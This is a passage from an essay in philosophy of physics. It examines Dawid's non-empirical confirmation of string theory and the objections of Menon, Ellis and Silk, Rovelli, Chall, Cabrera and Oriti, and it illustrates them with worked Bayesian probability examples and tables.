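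The example shows the size of this effect. Without a record, a failed search and an unexpected explanation together left the theory at 0.50 in the favourable case and at only 0.19 in the unfavourable one, where both observations were likely anyway. In a field where 87.5% of problems have few rivals, the same two observations lead to 0.89 in the favourable case and 0.81 in the unfavourable one. The physicist's doubts about the search and the surprises, which made a difference of thirty-one percentage points before, now make a difference of eight. (This assumes that the record covers all the theories in the field, so that nothing gets counted twice.)

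The failed search for alternatives also strengthens the argument from the track record, which on its own is open to selective comparison. Any new theory resembles earlier ones in some respects and differs from them in others, so someone who wants a high success rate can usually find a favourable comparison. For example, some defenders of MOND compare it to Bohr's quantum postulates, which De Baerdemaeker and Dawid call cherry-picking from the history of physics at best.

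Cherry-picking can change the answer a lot. If the historian who counted four successes and one failure had overlooked five other failures, the true success rate would be four in ten, so the new theory would start at 0.40. Requiring that a theory had no known rivals gives historians a way to select theories that doesn't depend on whether they later succeeded.

They still have to apply the rule evenly. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid mention one failed argument, which held that supersymmetric particles had to appear at fairly low energies because nothing else explained why the weak force and gravity operate at such different energy scales. In their view, the mistake was to demand that any acceptable theory remove this apparent fine-tuning, since such problems are often solved at a quite different level of description, if at all. They may be right, but it is easier to see what was wrong with an argument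 once experiments have gone against it, and a historian who excludes failures for reasons found afterwards will overstate the success rate.

Dawid thinks that for most theories, the past success of similar theories and the failed search for alternatives can together provide enough support. String theory also needs the unexpected explanations it has produced, as a sign that physicists understand this harder subject well enough for the success rate of earlier theories to apply.

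Suppose a physicist thinks there is an even chance that the new theory belongs with the earlier ones. If it does, its probability is 0.80, and if it doesn't, 0.18, so its initial probability is 0.49. Suppose also that an unexpected explanation is three times as likely when physicists understand the new field as well as the old one. Finding one then raises the odds that the theory belongs with the earlier ones to three to one, and the theory's probability to about 0.65.

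The factor of three may be generous. A judgement about alternatives concerns theories that nobody has written down, and physicists can learn a great deal about the consequences of one theory without learning anything about those. Unexpected explanations are therefore better evidence that physicists understand string theory than that they understand its possible alternatives.

Oriti agrees that an unexpected explanation supports a theory only when combined with something else, but he would pair it with the principle of proliferation, the idea that scientists should develop many competing theories. If several well-developed rivals existed and only one kept producing unexpected explanations, physicists could see that the surprises came from that theory and not from the problem. This suggestion fits badly with the no-alternatives argument, which weakens as more rivals appear.

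### Does the support depend on finely tuned probabilities?

In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, Tushar Menon (2018) objects to the no-alternatives argument because its theorem cannot guarantee more than a negligible rise in probability. He argues that a significant rise requires implausible starting probabilities for the number of rivals, which he calls gerrymandered. He concludes that if Dawid's programme is to succeed, it must do so without this formal version of the argument.

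Menon is right about the theorem, as the sceptic in the earlier example illustrates. But Dawid replies that the starting probabilities can come from the record of a successful field, and if they do, nobody has tuned them.

This reply works only if the record is strong enough to sway people who begin with doubts, which is also the standard Dawid sets in his 2017 paper.

To test this, we can extend the example by supposing that a field is either favourable or unfavourable. In a favourable field, 87.5% of problems have few rivals and theories are viable 80% of the time. In an unfavourable field, 10% of problems have few rivals and theories are viable 18% of the time. The chance of exactly four successes in five is about 41% in the favourable field and 0.43% in the unfavourable one, so this record is about 95 times as likely in the favourable field.

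| Initial probability that the field is favourable | Record | Probability afterwards | Probability that the next theory is viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 of 5 | 91% | 0.75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 of 5 | 9% | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 of 10 | 90% | 0.74 |

A short record is enough to persuade the moderate doubter, and one twice as long also persuades the sceptic, without either having to choose special probabilities. The reply to Menon therefore seems sound in principle, if the field has a long enough record.

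The calculation treats the theories as independent, like separate coin tosses. But theories in one research programme share principles, and if eight of them succeeded because one shared principle was right, the evidence is closer to one success than to eight. The theories must be similar enough for their successes to be evidence about the next one, but that similarity also means the record contains fewer independent successes than it appears to.

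In his reply, Dawid also concedes more to Menon than he may seem to. In the example, the track record raises the new theory's probability from 0.18 to 0.80. The failed search adds at most six percentage points, and nothing if the record already consists of theories without known rivals. The theorem Menon criticizes therefore contributes little to the confirmation, and the failed search matters mainly because it helps to decide which earlier theories belong in the record.

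### Why the support can never be conclusive

Dawid compares non-empirical evidence to testimony. Hearing about an event is less direct than witnessing it, and the best way to check a report is to go and look. Even so, enough reliable testimony can justify taking a fact for granted. Dawid imagines a world in which some form of non-empirical confirmation had succeeded every time for many generations. Distrusting it in that world would be as irrational as avoiding bridges in ours because Hume showed that the past does not guarantee the future.

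He thinks actual physics is far from that world and expects strong empirical tests to remain the only way to establish a theory conclusively. One reason is that scientists cannot test the hypothesis that a theory has few rivals the way they test a physical theory. They can only say, vaguely, that the hypothesis makes failed searches, past successes and unexpected explanations more likely. Even good evidence for these three things therefore supports the hypothesis only loosely.

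Dawid also holds that non-empirical confirmation can be significant only if experiments have confirmed theories elsewhere in the field. Dawid and colleagues illustrate this with philosophy. Philosophers often favour a theory because nobody has found another consistent answer to the question, which resembles a no-alternatives argument. But philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests from which to estimate how strongly the lack of alternatives supports a theory.

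In *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal Inference responding to George Ellis, Dawid explains that physicists should trust non-empirical grounds more when experiments confirm a theory first trusted on those grounds, and less when experiments refute one. He considers the method scientifically legitimate because it can fail in this way. In a field where tests have become rare, however, physicists have to rely on a success rate from an increasingly distant past.

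According to Dawid, physicists rely on a record of this kind even when they have plenty of data. In the late 1990s two groups measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and found signs that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists accepted the measurements, but most accepted the conclusion only after several years of ruling out other explanations. They had to infer from the lack of a convincing alternative that none existed, and Dawid argues this inference was reasonable only because similar inferences had worked fairly well before.

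The meta-inductive argument is harder to apply to the multiverse. Some versions of cosmic inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, imply that ours is one of many universes. Physicists can test what such a theory predicts about our universe, but not whether the others exist. Belief in the others would rest on the claim that no other consistent theory accounts for the observations. Nobody could check whether this inference was correct, so it could never be added to a record of successes and failures.

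Dawid does not decide what to conclude from this. Physicists might extend the trust a theory had earned in our universe to the multiverse and accept a greater risk of error, or they might decide that the method does not apply. Ellis replied that Dawid had made a good case that support for a theory can build up before any observation, and gave gravitational waves as an example. He also agreed with Dawid that nobody can test the method on untestable hypotheses.

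## The view that only a theory's own predictions can confirm it

Ellis had been less conciliatory three years earlier. In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) warned that some theorists wanted to exempt their theories from experimental testing, and named Dawid among those making the philosophical case for it. They hold that belief in a theory should grow when observations support it, and accuse Dawid of "moving the goalposts" by letting it grow for other reasons.

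### Why Ellis and Silk insist on tests

They also argue from history that elegant ideas repeatedly led researchers astray when data were scarce. Their examples include Ptolemy's Earth-centred cosmos, Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices, and Fred Hoyle's view that the universe has always looked much as it does now. Another is SU(5), a theory that merged the strong and electroweak forces but that experiments later went against.

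Hoyle's theory does little to undermine Dawid's view. It always competed with the big bang theory, so nobody could have argued that it had no rival. It does show that elegance is a poor guide, but Dawid agrees with that. SU(5) is a harder case for him, because physicists reached it by extending the methods that had just given them the standard model. It looks like the kind of theory that a good track record ought to favour.

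Ellis and Silk also doubt that a failed search for rivals is much evidence for a theory. Physicists may not have found the alternatives yet, or the problem may be misconceived. String theorists want a theory that unites all four forces, but gravity is an effect of curved space-time and may differ in kind from the other three. If so, there may be no such theory, and string theory could lack rivals and still be wrong. The no-alternatives theorem has the same weakness, since it works only if physicists' requirements for a theory are sound.

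Politicians and religious fundamentalists were already disputing climate science and evolution, and Ellis and Silk also feared that pseudoscientists would claim the same exemption from testing if physicists claimed it first. Ellis and Silk proposed that anyone defending a theory should be able to name an observation that would make them abandon it, and suggested that journals could publish speculative work under other headings, such as mathematical cosmology. The mathematician Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, welcomed the article in a blog post of the same name, *Defend the Integrity of Physics*, though he thought the issue complicated.

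Harm to public trust is a reason for physicists to choose their words carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a track record makes a theory more probable. The comparison with pseudoscience is relevant to that question, because a kind of evidence that anyone could claim would be worthless. Creationists can say that no other account explains life and can list surprising things that creation explains, but they lack a series of similar theories that later passed tests they could have failed. In his 2020 reply to critics, Dawid argues that meta-empirical confirmation is discriminating enough to be a non-trivial sign of viability, and the need for a track record is the most obvious reason to agree.

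Ellis and Silk's demand for testability is also less opposed to Dawid's view than it seems, because it concerns which theories count as science. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*, the demand would disqualify most of the leading theories of the past forty years. That is right if "testable" means testable with equipment anyone can foresee. If it means testable in principle, Dawid accepts something close to the demand, since he excludes theories that would make no predictions even when fully worked out.

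The disagreement is about how much to believe a testable theory before anyone has tested it. Ellis and Silk take Dawid to conclude that "string theory should be taken to be valid", but he claims only that its probability can become fairly high.

### Rovelli's line between tentative and reliable theories

Rovelli accepts that scientists have always trusted some theories before testing them. Kepler trusted Copernicus before Copernican astronomy made better predictions than Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone had seen the Sun bend light. Rovelli thinks they had good reasons. He argues that the success of theoretical physics would be incomprehensible if theorists chose their ideas at random. This is close to Dawid's reasoning, because it treats past success as evidence that physicists have some way of finding good theories before the data arrive.

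Rovelli disagrees with Dawid about what such reasons can achieve. He thinks they belong to a "preliminary appraisal", which leaves a theory tentative. In his view, only tests can make a theory reliable, meaning that people can stake their lives on it within its domain, as they do with Newtonian mechanics. He says no sensible person would stake their life on a prediction of string theory.

His explanation is psychological. People gather arguments for what they already believe. Scientists who have devoted their lives to a theory find it hard to give up, but an experiment can contradict the theory regardless of what they want.

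The no-alternatives model does not account for this. It starts from the fact that scientists searched hard and found no rival, but the people who judge proposed rivals usually work on the existing theory. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a search fails with probability 0.9 if there are few rivals and 0.3 if there are many. Suppose also that when physicists find a good rival, they wrongly dismiss it half the time. The probability that they report finding none is then 0.95 if there are few rivals and 0.65 if there are many. Their report raises the theory's probability from 0.18 to only 0.21, whereas an unbiased search raised it to 0.30.

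Rovelli adds that any theory, right or wrong, has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a competitor of string theory, also call their theory the only game in town, and they are right under their assumptions. The claim that a theory has no rivals is therefore no better supported than the assumptions behind it.

His clearest example is medicine. He credits most of its success, and the doubling of life expectancy, to statistical tests of whether remedies work. This overstates the case, because clean water, better food and vaccines had lengthened lives considerably before controlled trials became routine in the mid-twentieth century. But he is right that remedies need such tests. Researchers have respectable reasons to think each drug they take into human trials will work, yet roughly nine in ten never win approval.

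But the low success rate of new drugs is itself a track record. If it justifies distrust of untested drugs, a high success rate in some part of physics would justify more trust in untested theories there. Rovelli holds that physicists' untested ideas are often wrong too, and mentions the supersymmetric particles that many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find, but which it has not found. He and Dawid therefore disagree partly about how often such ideas succeed, and the history of physics could help to settle that.

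### The dispute over the word "confirmation"

Rovelli also objects to Dawid's use of the word "confirmation". In the Bayesian sense, he points out, seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus confirms the theory that most Londoners are Chinese. Suppose the theory starts with a probability of one in a million, and the next passer-by will be Chinese with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. If the passer-by is Chinese, the theory's probability rises thirtyfold, but only to about 30 in a million, and nobody would believe the theory. Rovelli complains that some string theorists, whose theory has no confirmation in the ordinary sense, were all too happy to hear that it had plenty in the Bayesian sense.

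Dawid replies that he had to use "confirmation" as philosophers do. He says that philosophers of science take a paper with "confirmation" in its title and no further explanation to be using the word in its Bayesian sense, although a few, such as Peter Achinstein, reject that usage. He invites readers who dislike the term to substitute "non-empirical theory assessment", provided they take this to mean estimating the probability that a theory is viable. He later changed the name to "meta-empirical confirmation", which keeps the disputed word.

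This reply is not enough, because Dawid needs more than the Bayesian sense of confirmation. He says himself that merely raising a theory's probability is too weak to be interesting. He wants "significant" confirmation, which brings a theory to a substantial probability from a wide range of starting probabilities. This is much closer to what physicists mean by "confirmation", so using a different word would not remove the disagreement.

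Rovelli further objects that a sliding scale of probabilities hides the boundary between established and speculative theories. He describes the Higgs particle as the weakest of the confirmed theories, with a reliability of five sigma, and mistakenly converts this into a Bayesian degree of confidence of 99.9999%. Five sigma means that if the particle did not exist, chance alone would produce such a strong signal only about once in 3.5 million attempts. The probability that the particle exists also depends on how plausible it was beforehand and on what else could have caused the signal. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported a result of about six sigma suggesting that neutrinos travelled faster than light. Few of their colleagues believed it, and the team later traced it largely to a badly connected cable.

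Judgements about other possible explanations are therefore part of ordinary testing. In his letter to Inference, Dawid argues that if such judgements matter when physicists interpret data, as with the accelerating expansion of the universe, it is implausible to ignore them where data are missing. He thinks there are many degrees of confidence between having settled whether a theory is viable and having no idea.

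This shows that the weight is not zero, but it could still be small. The astronomers' data had already excluded most explanations of the dim supernovae, so they needed judgement only to assess the few that were left. Scientists assessing an untested theory have to rely on judgement alone.

Rovelli is astonished that Joseph Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. In the running example, no amount of non-empirical evidence could raise a theory's probability above 90%, because even a theory with few rivals fails one time in ten. A probability as high as Polchinski's requires near certainty that string theory has no serious rivals and that physicists are right about what a successful theory must look like.

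### Witnesses with an interest in the outcome

Dawid answers the suspicion that indirect evidence is always weak by comparing it with testimony. Scientists already depend on testimony, since no physicist has repeated more than a tiny share of the measurements that physics relies on. Dawid says that whether testimony about something is reliable enough is a factual question to be settled case by case.

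Indirect evidence for a theory is stronger when its sources are independent, just as ten strangers who each saw an accident are better witnesses than ten friends of the driver who have discussed it. By this standard, Dawid's three arguments are not equally good. Two are weaker because they rely mainly on string theorists' own judgments about whether string theory has serious rivals and whether its explanations were unexpected. The third relies on the success of earlier theories, which was decided by experimenters, most of whom had no stake in a theory that came later.

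Rovelli's worry about bias is therefore weakest against the argument from the track record. A partisan can make a biased choice of which theories to include in the record, but other historians can check that choice.

### Does ordinary testing already include the track record?

In *Doubts for Dawid's non-empirical theory assessment* (2018), the philosopher Cristin Chall argues that the meta-inductive argument from a research programme's track record adds nothing, because ordinary testing already serves its purpose.

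A new theory in an established field has to reproduce what its predecessor got right. General relativity, for example, predicts nearly the same planetary orbits as Newton's theory, so the centuries of observations that supported Newton's theory also support general relativity. Physicists can establish this support by comparing general relativity's own predictions with the data, without an argument from a track record. If they then treat the success of Newton's theory as a further reason to trust general relativity, they count the same observations twice.

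Chall also argues that because Dawid's three arguments depend on one another, the failure of one casts doubt on his whole account. Dawid can hardly reject this step, since he says that none of the three is significant alone.

Chall considers the other two arguments problematic as well, especially for string theory. *Non-Empirical Modelling and Theorizing* (Chall 2019) repeats the criticism of Dawid and offers a separate account of scientific progress, which combines Imre Lakatos's idea of research programmes with Larry Laudan's idea that science grows by solving problems.

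Even a paper that applies Dawid's method lends the objection some plausibility. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* describes the meta-inductive argument as the one that most closely resembles traditional empirical assessment, and this resemblance makes it easier to suspect that the two are the same.

Dawid's 2017 paper, published before Chall's, provides the basis for a reply. General relativity predicts where Mercury will be next year, but no single theory predicts what share of a field's theories will pass their tests. This success rate is therefore non-empirical evidence in Dawid's sense, and physicists do not take it into account when they check each theory against the data.

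The reply needs some revision, because a successor that reproduces its predecessor's results does predict that the predecessor will pass its tests, at least where the two agree. General relativity, for example, predicts that Newton's theory will work well for most of the solar system. If the newest theory in a field contains all the successful earlier ones as special cases, it predicts every success in the field's track record.

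The newest theory does not, however, predict which theories physicists would propose. Suppose that four of a field's five theories passed their tests. If physicists had also proposed three others that failed, the newest theory would still predict the same result for every experiment, but the success rate would be four in eight instead of four in five. The rate is therefore separate evidence, because it measures how often the theories physicists settle on turn out to be right.

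### One experiment, two kinds of support

Chall's objection is hardest to answer when a single experiment both tests an older theory and adds a success to the record. In 1983, experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discovered the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force. The particles' masses were close to the values physicists had predicted from the standard model.

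The standard model explains particle masses with the Higgs hypothesis, and Stockholm University quotes Dawid as saying that no other satisfactory explanation was in sight. The discovery of the Higgs particle therefore supported the hypothesis in the ordinary way. It was also a success for the standard model, which, in Dawid's view, physicists had first trusted for lack of alternatives. Citing both the discovery and the model's success in favour of the Higgs hypothesis may seem to count one experiment twice.

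The earlier example of favourable and unfavourable fields shows when this view is mistaken. Suppose a physicist thinks the two kinds of field equally likely. In a favourable field, an older theory passes its test with probability 0.8, and if it does, a new theory built on it is viable with probability 0.8. In an unfavourable field, both probabilities are 0.18. In either field, if the older theory fails its test, the new one is not viable.

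| What the physicist takes into account | Probability that the new theory is viable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.34 |
| The older theory passed, and the new one depends on it | 0.49 |
| The success also makes it likelier that the field is favourable | 0.69 |
| The same success again, as part of the field's record | 0.77 |

The rise from 0.34 to 0.49 is ordinary testing, since the new theory needed the older one to be right, and it was. The rise from 0.49 to 0.69 happens because the success raises the probability that the field is favourable from 50% to 82%, which makes the new theory's additions to the older one more credible. Applying Bayes' theorem once to the experiment gives 0.69, which includes both kinds of support without counting the experiment twice. In the last row, the physicist does count it twice, by starting from 0.69 and then citing the field's record, which includes the same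 success, as a further reason to believe the theory.

The meta-inductive argument therefore affects the result. A defender of Chall could call both increases ordinary testing, but a physicist who left out the second would stop at 0.49, which is too low given their own assumptions.

The objection is still partly right, because 15 of the 35 percentage points that the experiment adds come from ordinary testing. An advocate of the meta-inductive argument can attribute only the other 20 to the research programme's track record.

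The objection also affects how historians should count successes. When each theory absorbs the one before it, later theories pass many tests just by repeating their predecessors' results. Only tests of what a theory added can show that physicists tend to be right beyond the existing data. Suppose four of five theories succeeded, but two of those successes came entirely from inherited results. Experimenters have then tested what only three theories added, and two of those passed. The success rate falls from 80% to 67%, and the sample is small.

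When a new theory adds little to the old one, ordinary testing covers nearly all of it, and the track record hardly matters. When it adds a great deal, the record matters much more, but it is less clear that the new theory belongs with its predecessors. The table assumes that it does. Suppose instead that the new theory is so unfamiliar that its probability, if the older theory passes, is 0.18 in either kind of field. The experiment then doubles its probability from 0.09 to 0.18, but the whole increase comes from ordinary testing. Here the meta-inductive argument adds no support, and a failed search for rivals and any unexpected explanations have to support the theory without it.

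## The view that past success justifies work on a theory, not belief in it

A theory may be worth working on even if it is too unfamiliar to share its predecessors' success rate. Physicists must choose research topics long before they can test which theories are viable, and some philosophers think that Dawid's arguments apply to this choice, not to belief. On their view, a research programme's past success gives physicists a reason to work on its next theory, but little reason to believe that the theory will pass its tests.

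### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they choose it over its competitors and treat it "as if it were true". They pursue a theory when they develop it, explore its consequences or try to repair its faults. *Scientific Promise* (2026) explains that science needs both because, if scientists worked only on well-supported theories, a new theory could never gather support.

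The standards for pursuing a theory are more permissive than those for accepting it, but they also differ in kind. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out that if pursuit simply required less evidence than acceptance, everyone would still work on the best-established theories. Some of those have little left to discover, while an unfinished theory with serious faults may be able to solve a problem that all the others have failed to solve.

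Laudan's own rule was that it is rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress, meaning the one whose theories are improving fastest at solving problems. Barbara von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticized the rule, mainly with cognitive science in mind. One difficulty with the rule is that a tradition's rate of progress depends on how many people work on it.

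Philosophers have still not reached general agreement on a rule for which theories to pursue. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) offers one account. It denies that judging a theory worth pursuing is anything like meta-empirical confirmation, but allows that reasons for belief often affect which theories deserve pursuit. Philosophers have also used the distinction between pursuit and belief outside string theory. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023), for example, applies it to cosmic inflation.

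### Dawid's arguments as reasons for pursuit

Frank Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, argues that both sides of the debate over string theory have confused pursuing a theory with believing it. Physicists can decide to pursue a theory, whereas nobody can believe one at will. A laboratory can sensibly pursue ten incompatible hypotheses to find out which survives, though nobody could reasonably believe all ten. Physicists can also work on an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.

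Cabrera accepts that a failed search for rivals can raise a theory's probability, but doubts that it can usually give scientists knowledge. He finds it much more convincing as a reason to keep working on the theory. If only one theory offers any hope of explaining something, physicists should obviously keep developing it, even if it has serious problems. This version of the argument still holds if a rival is discovered. If string theory and loop quantum gravity are equally well supported, physicists can pursue both.

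He treats the track record as an argument by analogy. Scientists often use analogies to decide what to try, as when Ernest Rutherford modelled the atom on the solar system. A new theory that resembles successful ones may be easier to understand and develop, and may yield predictions sooner.

Cabrera thinks the unexpected explanations fit the pursuit view best, because scientists want theories that explain a lot as well as theories that are probable. These aims can conflict, since a theory can never be more probable than its own consequences. Cabrera's example is that Newton's theory of gravity cannot be more probable than Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies taken together. Newton's theory corrects those laws slightly, so it doesn't strictly imply them, but the point holds for anything a theory does imply. Wide scope therefore can't be a sign of truth, though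 it can make a theory worth pursuing.

Dawid's argument, however, depends on surprise rather than scope. He treats surprise as evidence that few theories are possible, and such evidence can raise the probability of both the theory and its consequences.

It is also hard to treat a track record as a purely practical reason to work on a theory. If four in five of a field's theories have passed their tests, a research council has a good reason to fund the next one, but mainly because the record makes it more probable that the theory will succeed. Without that effect on probability, the only remaining reason would be the advantages of familiarity, which a programme with a poor record could also offer.

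One might object that pursuit is just a weaker form of belief, since few people would work on a theory with no chance of being right. On this view, pursuit might require a probability above 0.1 or 0.2, and belief one above 0.5. Cabrera replies that scientists sensibly pursue theories they know to be false. General relativity and quantum theory contradict each other in their present forms, so the probability that both are true is zero, but physicists work on both.

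This reply is weaker if the probability in question is that a theory is viable, because both theories can be viable within the ranges where physicists use them. Cabrera's better reply is that whether to pursue a theory also depends on cost, ethics, feasibility and whether the work will produce methods useful elsewhere, none of which bears on whether the theory is right.

### A quarrel without a revolution

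In his 2013 book, Dawid attributes the dispute over string theory to a change in scientific method. String theorists had unintentionally adopted a new way of assessing theories, while their critics kept the old one. Cabrera thinks no such change took place. When string theorists express "trust" in their theory, they may mean that it is probably right or that it is well worth working on, and their critics also blur the two. He quotes Woit complaining that prominent theorists chose to believe string theory must be true rather than give up on it, as if believing it and abandoning it were the only options.

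Cabrera supports this view with a dilemma. If "trust" means belief, then Dawid attributes to string theorists a confidence that many of them say they lack. Brian Greene, for example, calls the theory a "work in progress". If "trust" means a judgement that the theory is worth pursuing, then there was no revolution, because scientists never agreed on rules for which theories to pursue.

Even Polchinski's figure of 98.5%, which astonished Rovelli, may not have been a serious estimate. Cabrera notes that Polchinski called such calculations "statistical games" and said the real point was that there was fascinating physics to explore.

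But some string theorists clearly did mean belief. In 1998 Schwarz, one of the theory's founders, wrote that it "must almost certainly be correct". Dawid also knows the difference between reasons to work on a theory and reasons to believe it, and he means the latter, though he may be wrong about how strong they are. An anonymous reviewer told Cabrera that at the Munich workshop Dawid had explicitly called his arguments reasons to believe.

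Cabrera also applies a stricter standard than Dawid does, asking whether the arguments can justify knowledge or "full-fledged belief" rather than a fairly high probability. A physicist who assigns a theory a 0.6 probability of being viable does not know that it is viable, but has learned more about it than that it is worth pursuing.

### How physicists judged string theory's promise

If the dispute over string theory arose because physicists confused whether to believe a theory with whether to work on it, it should fade once everyone separates the two questions. The history in Ritson's *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-Empirical Physics* suggests that it would not, because the physicists also disagreed about how promising string theory was.

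In a 2010 lecture, Andrew Strominger, a string theorist, gave string theory a report card, with an A for inspiring pure mathematics and a B for inspiring other areas of physics. He expected experts to agree on the grades but not on whether they were enough to pass. String theory, he said, was the only student in the class, so failing it would mean closing the school. Lubos Motl, a fervent supporter of the theory, and Woit both wrote that Strominger had described the situation correctly. Motl agreed that failing string theory would mean closing the school, but Woit thought physicists should try other ideas.

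Ritson analyses such disputes using the philosopher Ernan McMullin's notion of fertility. A theory's proven fertility is its record of suggesting the right changes at the right time, and its untested fertility is its potential for further development. Physicists on both sides largely agreed on the requirements for a quantum theory of gravity and on what string theory had achieved, but they disagreed about what those achievements implied for the theory's further development.

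One requirement, from general relativity, is that space and time change shape in response to matter. String theorists usually calculate as if strings moved through a fixed space and time. Smolin considered this the theory's chief weakness. Polchinski replied that the fault lay in the mathematical language, not the physics, and that physicists would improve the language. Rovelli thought it wiser to build the requirement in from the start, as loop quantum gravity does.

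The physicists also drew different conclusions from the same success. In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the possible internal states of certain idealized black holes. Their count matched the entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had predicted by other means in the 1970s. The string theorist Michael Duff took this as a sign that physicists were on the right track. Rovelli considered it a partial success that could not decide between the programmes, because loop quantum gravity had also partly solved the same problem.

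Ritson agrees with Cabrera that there was no revolution, partly because string theorists were divided. Calculations in the early 2000s suggested that the theory had perhaps 10<sup>500</sup> versions, each describing a different possible universe. Some string theorists proposed to explain features of our universe by noting that observers can exist only in universes suited to life, while others thought this amounted to giving up. After a panel debate at a 2005 conference, the audience voted against this kind of explanation by about four to one, according to one physicist's estimate.

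Ritson also notes that very few critics thought physicists should stop working on string theory. Smolin and Woit mostly objected that it received too large a share of the field's people and money. Dawid's defence is of limited use against critics who already accept that the theory deserves pursuit, and Cabrera's distinction has little left to settle.

### How trust can starve the search for rivals

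The size of that share affects the evidence. When Rovelli heard that string theory's methods had proved useful in other areas of physics, he answered that after such an enormous investment it would be strange if they had not. A lack of rivals may have a similar explanation. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti argues that physicists can declare that a theory has no alternatives in two ways, neither of which provides much evidence about its viability.

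Researchers can make a theory seem to have no serious rivals by defining the problem so narrowly that only one theory qualifies, as Rovelli also pointed out. For instance, they can require a theory of quantum gravity to unify all the forces as well. They can also dismiss rivals as underdeveloped. But a rival with few researchers will almost always be underdeveloped, so its lack of development may show only that few people have worked on it. Oriti raises the possibility of judging a programme by its progress relative to the time, people and money it has received, which would also help with the difficulty in Laudan's rule.

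Oriti mainly worries that the no-alternatives argument reinforces the consensus it started from. Physicists trust the leading theory because it has no rivals, so fewer of them look for rivals and none turn up.

Suppose ten physicists could each spend a decade looking for a rival to the theory from the earlier examples, which starts with a probability of 0.18. Anyone who looks finds a rival with probability 0.2 if many exist and 0.02 if few do. If nobody looks, the theory stays at 0.18. If one physicist looks and finds nothing, it rises to about 0.20, and if five look and find nothing, it rises to 0.29. In each case the ten can truthfully report that no rival is known.

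Suppose five of them look during the first decade and find nothing. This encourages four to join the leading programme. The fifth finds nothing in the second decade and joins too.

| | Physicists looking for rivals | Probability of the theory, given the actual search | Probability for someone who assumes that five are always looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| After the first decade | 5 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
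| After the second decade | 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| After the third decade | 0 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

By the end, a physicist who counts the decades without a rival, but not the people searching, thinks the theory will probably prove viable. The evidence still makes it more likely to fail. (Even 0.32 may be too high, because the calculation treats the searchers as independent, while real physicists share much of their training and many of their ideas.)

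Careful accounting would correct this mistake, but physicists would still have to look for the missing rivals. If many exist, one physicist has a 20% chance of finding at least one in a decade, and five have a 67% chance. Once everybody has joined the leading programme, nobody is looking for the theory that might replace it, even if physicists know that the probability is only 0.32.

Oriti therefore recommends that when physicists are tempted to say a theory has no alternatives, they should instead put more effort into developing some. He takes this principle of proliferation from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and traces it back to Mill. Individual physicists can still stick to the theory they like best, as long as the field keeps developing others. Well-developed rivals can also suggest tests of the leading theory that its supporters would not have thought of.

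He goes further and says that the no-alternatives argument adds nothing to physicists' reasons for rejecting the known rivals. This is too strong, because those reasons concern only the known rivals, while a long and well-staffed search is also evidence about theories that nobody has thought of.

### Dawid's replies

In his 2020 reply to critics, Dawid argues that accepting his kind of confirmation is a reason to pursue alternative programmes, not to suppress them. The example of the ten physicists supports him. If a failed search for alternatives is evidence only to the extent that people have searched, string theorists who want to cite it should want work on rivals to be funded. A search that found an alternative would also be valuable.

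This shows that the field should search for rival theories, but not that it will. Dawid (2017) mentions that a young physicist may choose the most popular theory because it offers the best job prospects. Searching for rivals benefits the whole field but puts the searcher's own career at risk, so too few people are likely to volunteer. Funding bodies would probably have to set aside money for it.

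In the 2017 paper, Dawid also replies to the suggestion that physicists need only ask which theories are worth working on. He accepts that many good reasons for working on a theory have nothing to do with its viability, but argues that such reasons can support opposite choices. Finishing an existing theory before starting the tedious search for another may be efficient, but starting afresh may be better than following worn-out ways of thinking. In his view, such practical reasons are convincing only if all the theories are about equally promising, so a strong commitment to one theory depends on a good reason to think it viable.

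He is right that probabilities matter here, but the probability need not be high. A theory with a 20% chance of being viable may deserve most of a field's effort if every known rival has a 2% chance. A physicist could sensibly spend a career on it while expecting it to fail.

Dawid's last reply is that the value of assessing a theory depends on the purpose of the research. Medical researchers looking for a cure may assess an approach only to decide whether to continue with it, since only a working cure counts in the end. Fundamental physicists mostly want to know what the world is like, so the probability that a theory is viable is itself a result. Dawid compares it with learning that a comet impact very probably killed off the dinosaurs, which would be worth knowing even if nobody could ever settle the matter. He adds that physicists may now wait longer than a generation for a decisive test,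 and that treating them as knowing nothing in the meantime would misrepresent what they know.

This is a good reason to want such a probability, but whether physicists have one worth reporting depends on the quality of the evidence. A figure like the 0.66 in the table would be a mistake.

### Which decisions would differ

*Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?*, a 2016 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, concluded after the Munich workshop that string theory does not need such confirmation. This seems right for many everyday decisions.

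Suppose the ten physicists know of two theories, a leading one with a probability of 0.30 and a rival with 0.05, and that at most one is viable. Suppose also that anyone who works on a viable theory has a 20% chance of bringing it to a successful test. Each extra person on a theory adds less than the one before, so the best division is nine physicists on the leading theory and one on the rival. Doubling both probabilities, to 0.60 and 0.10, does not change this division, because only their ratio matters. So someone could think the leading theory twice as likely as Cabrera's most cautious string theorist does and still agree with that theorist about every appointment.

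Smolin and Woit disputed the ratio. If the rival's probability were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the best division would be seven and three.

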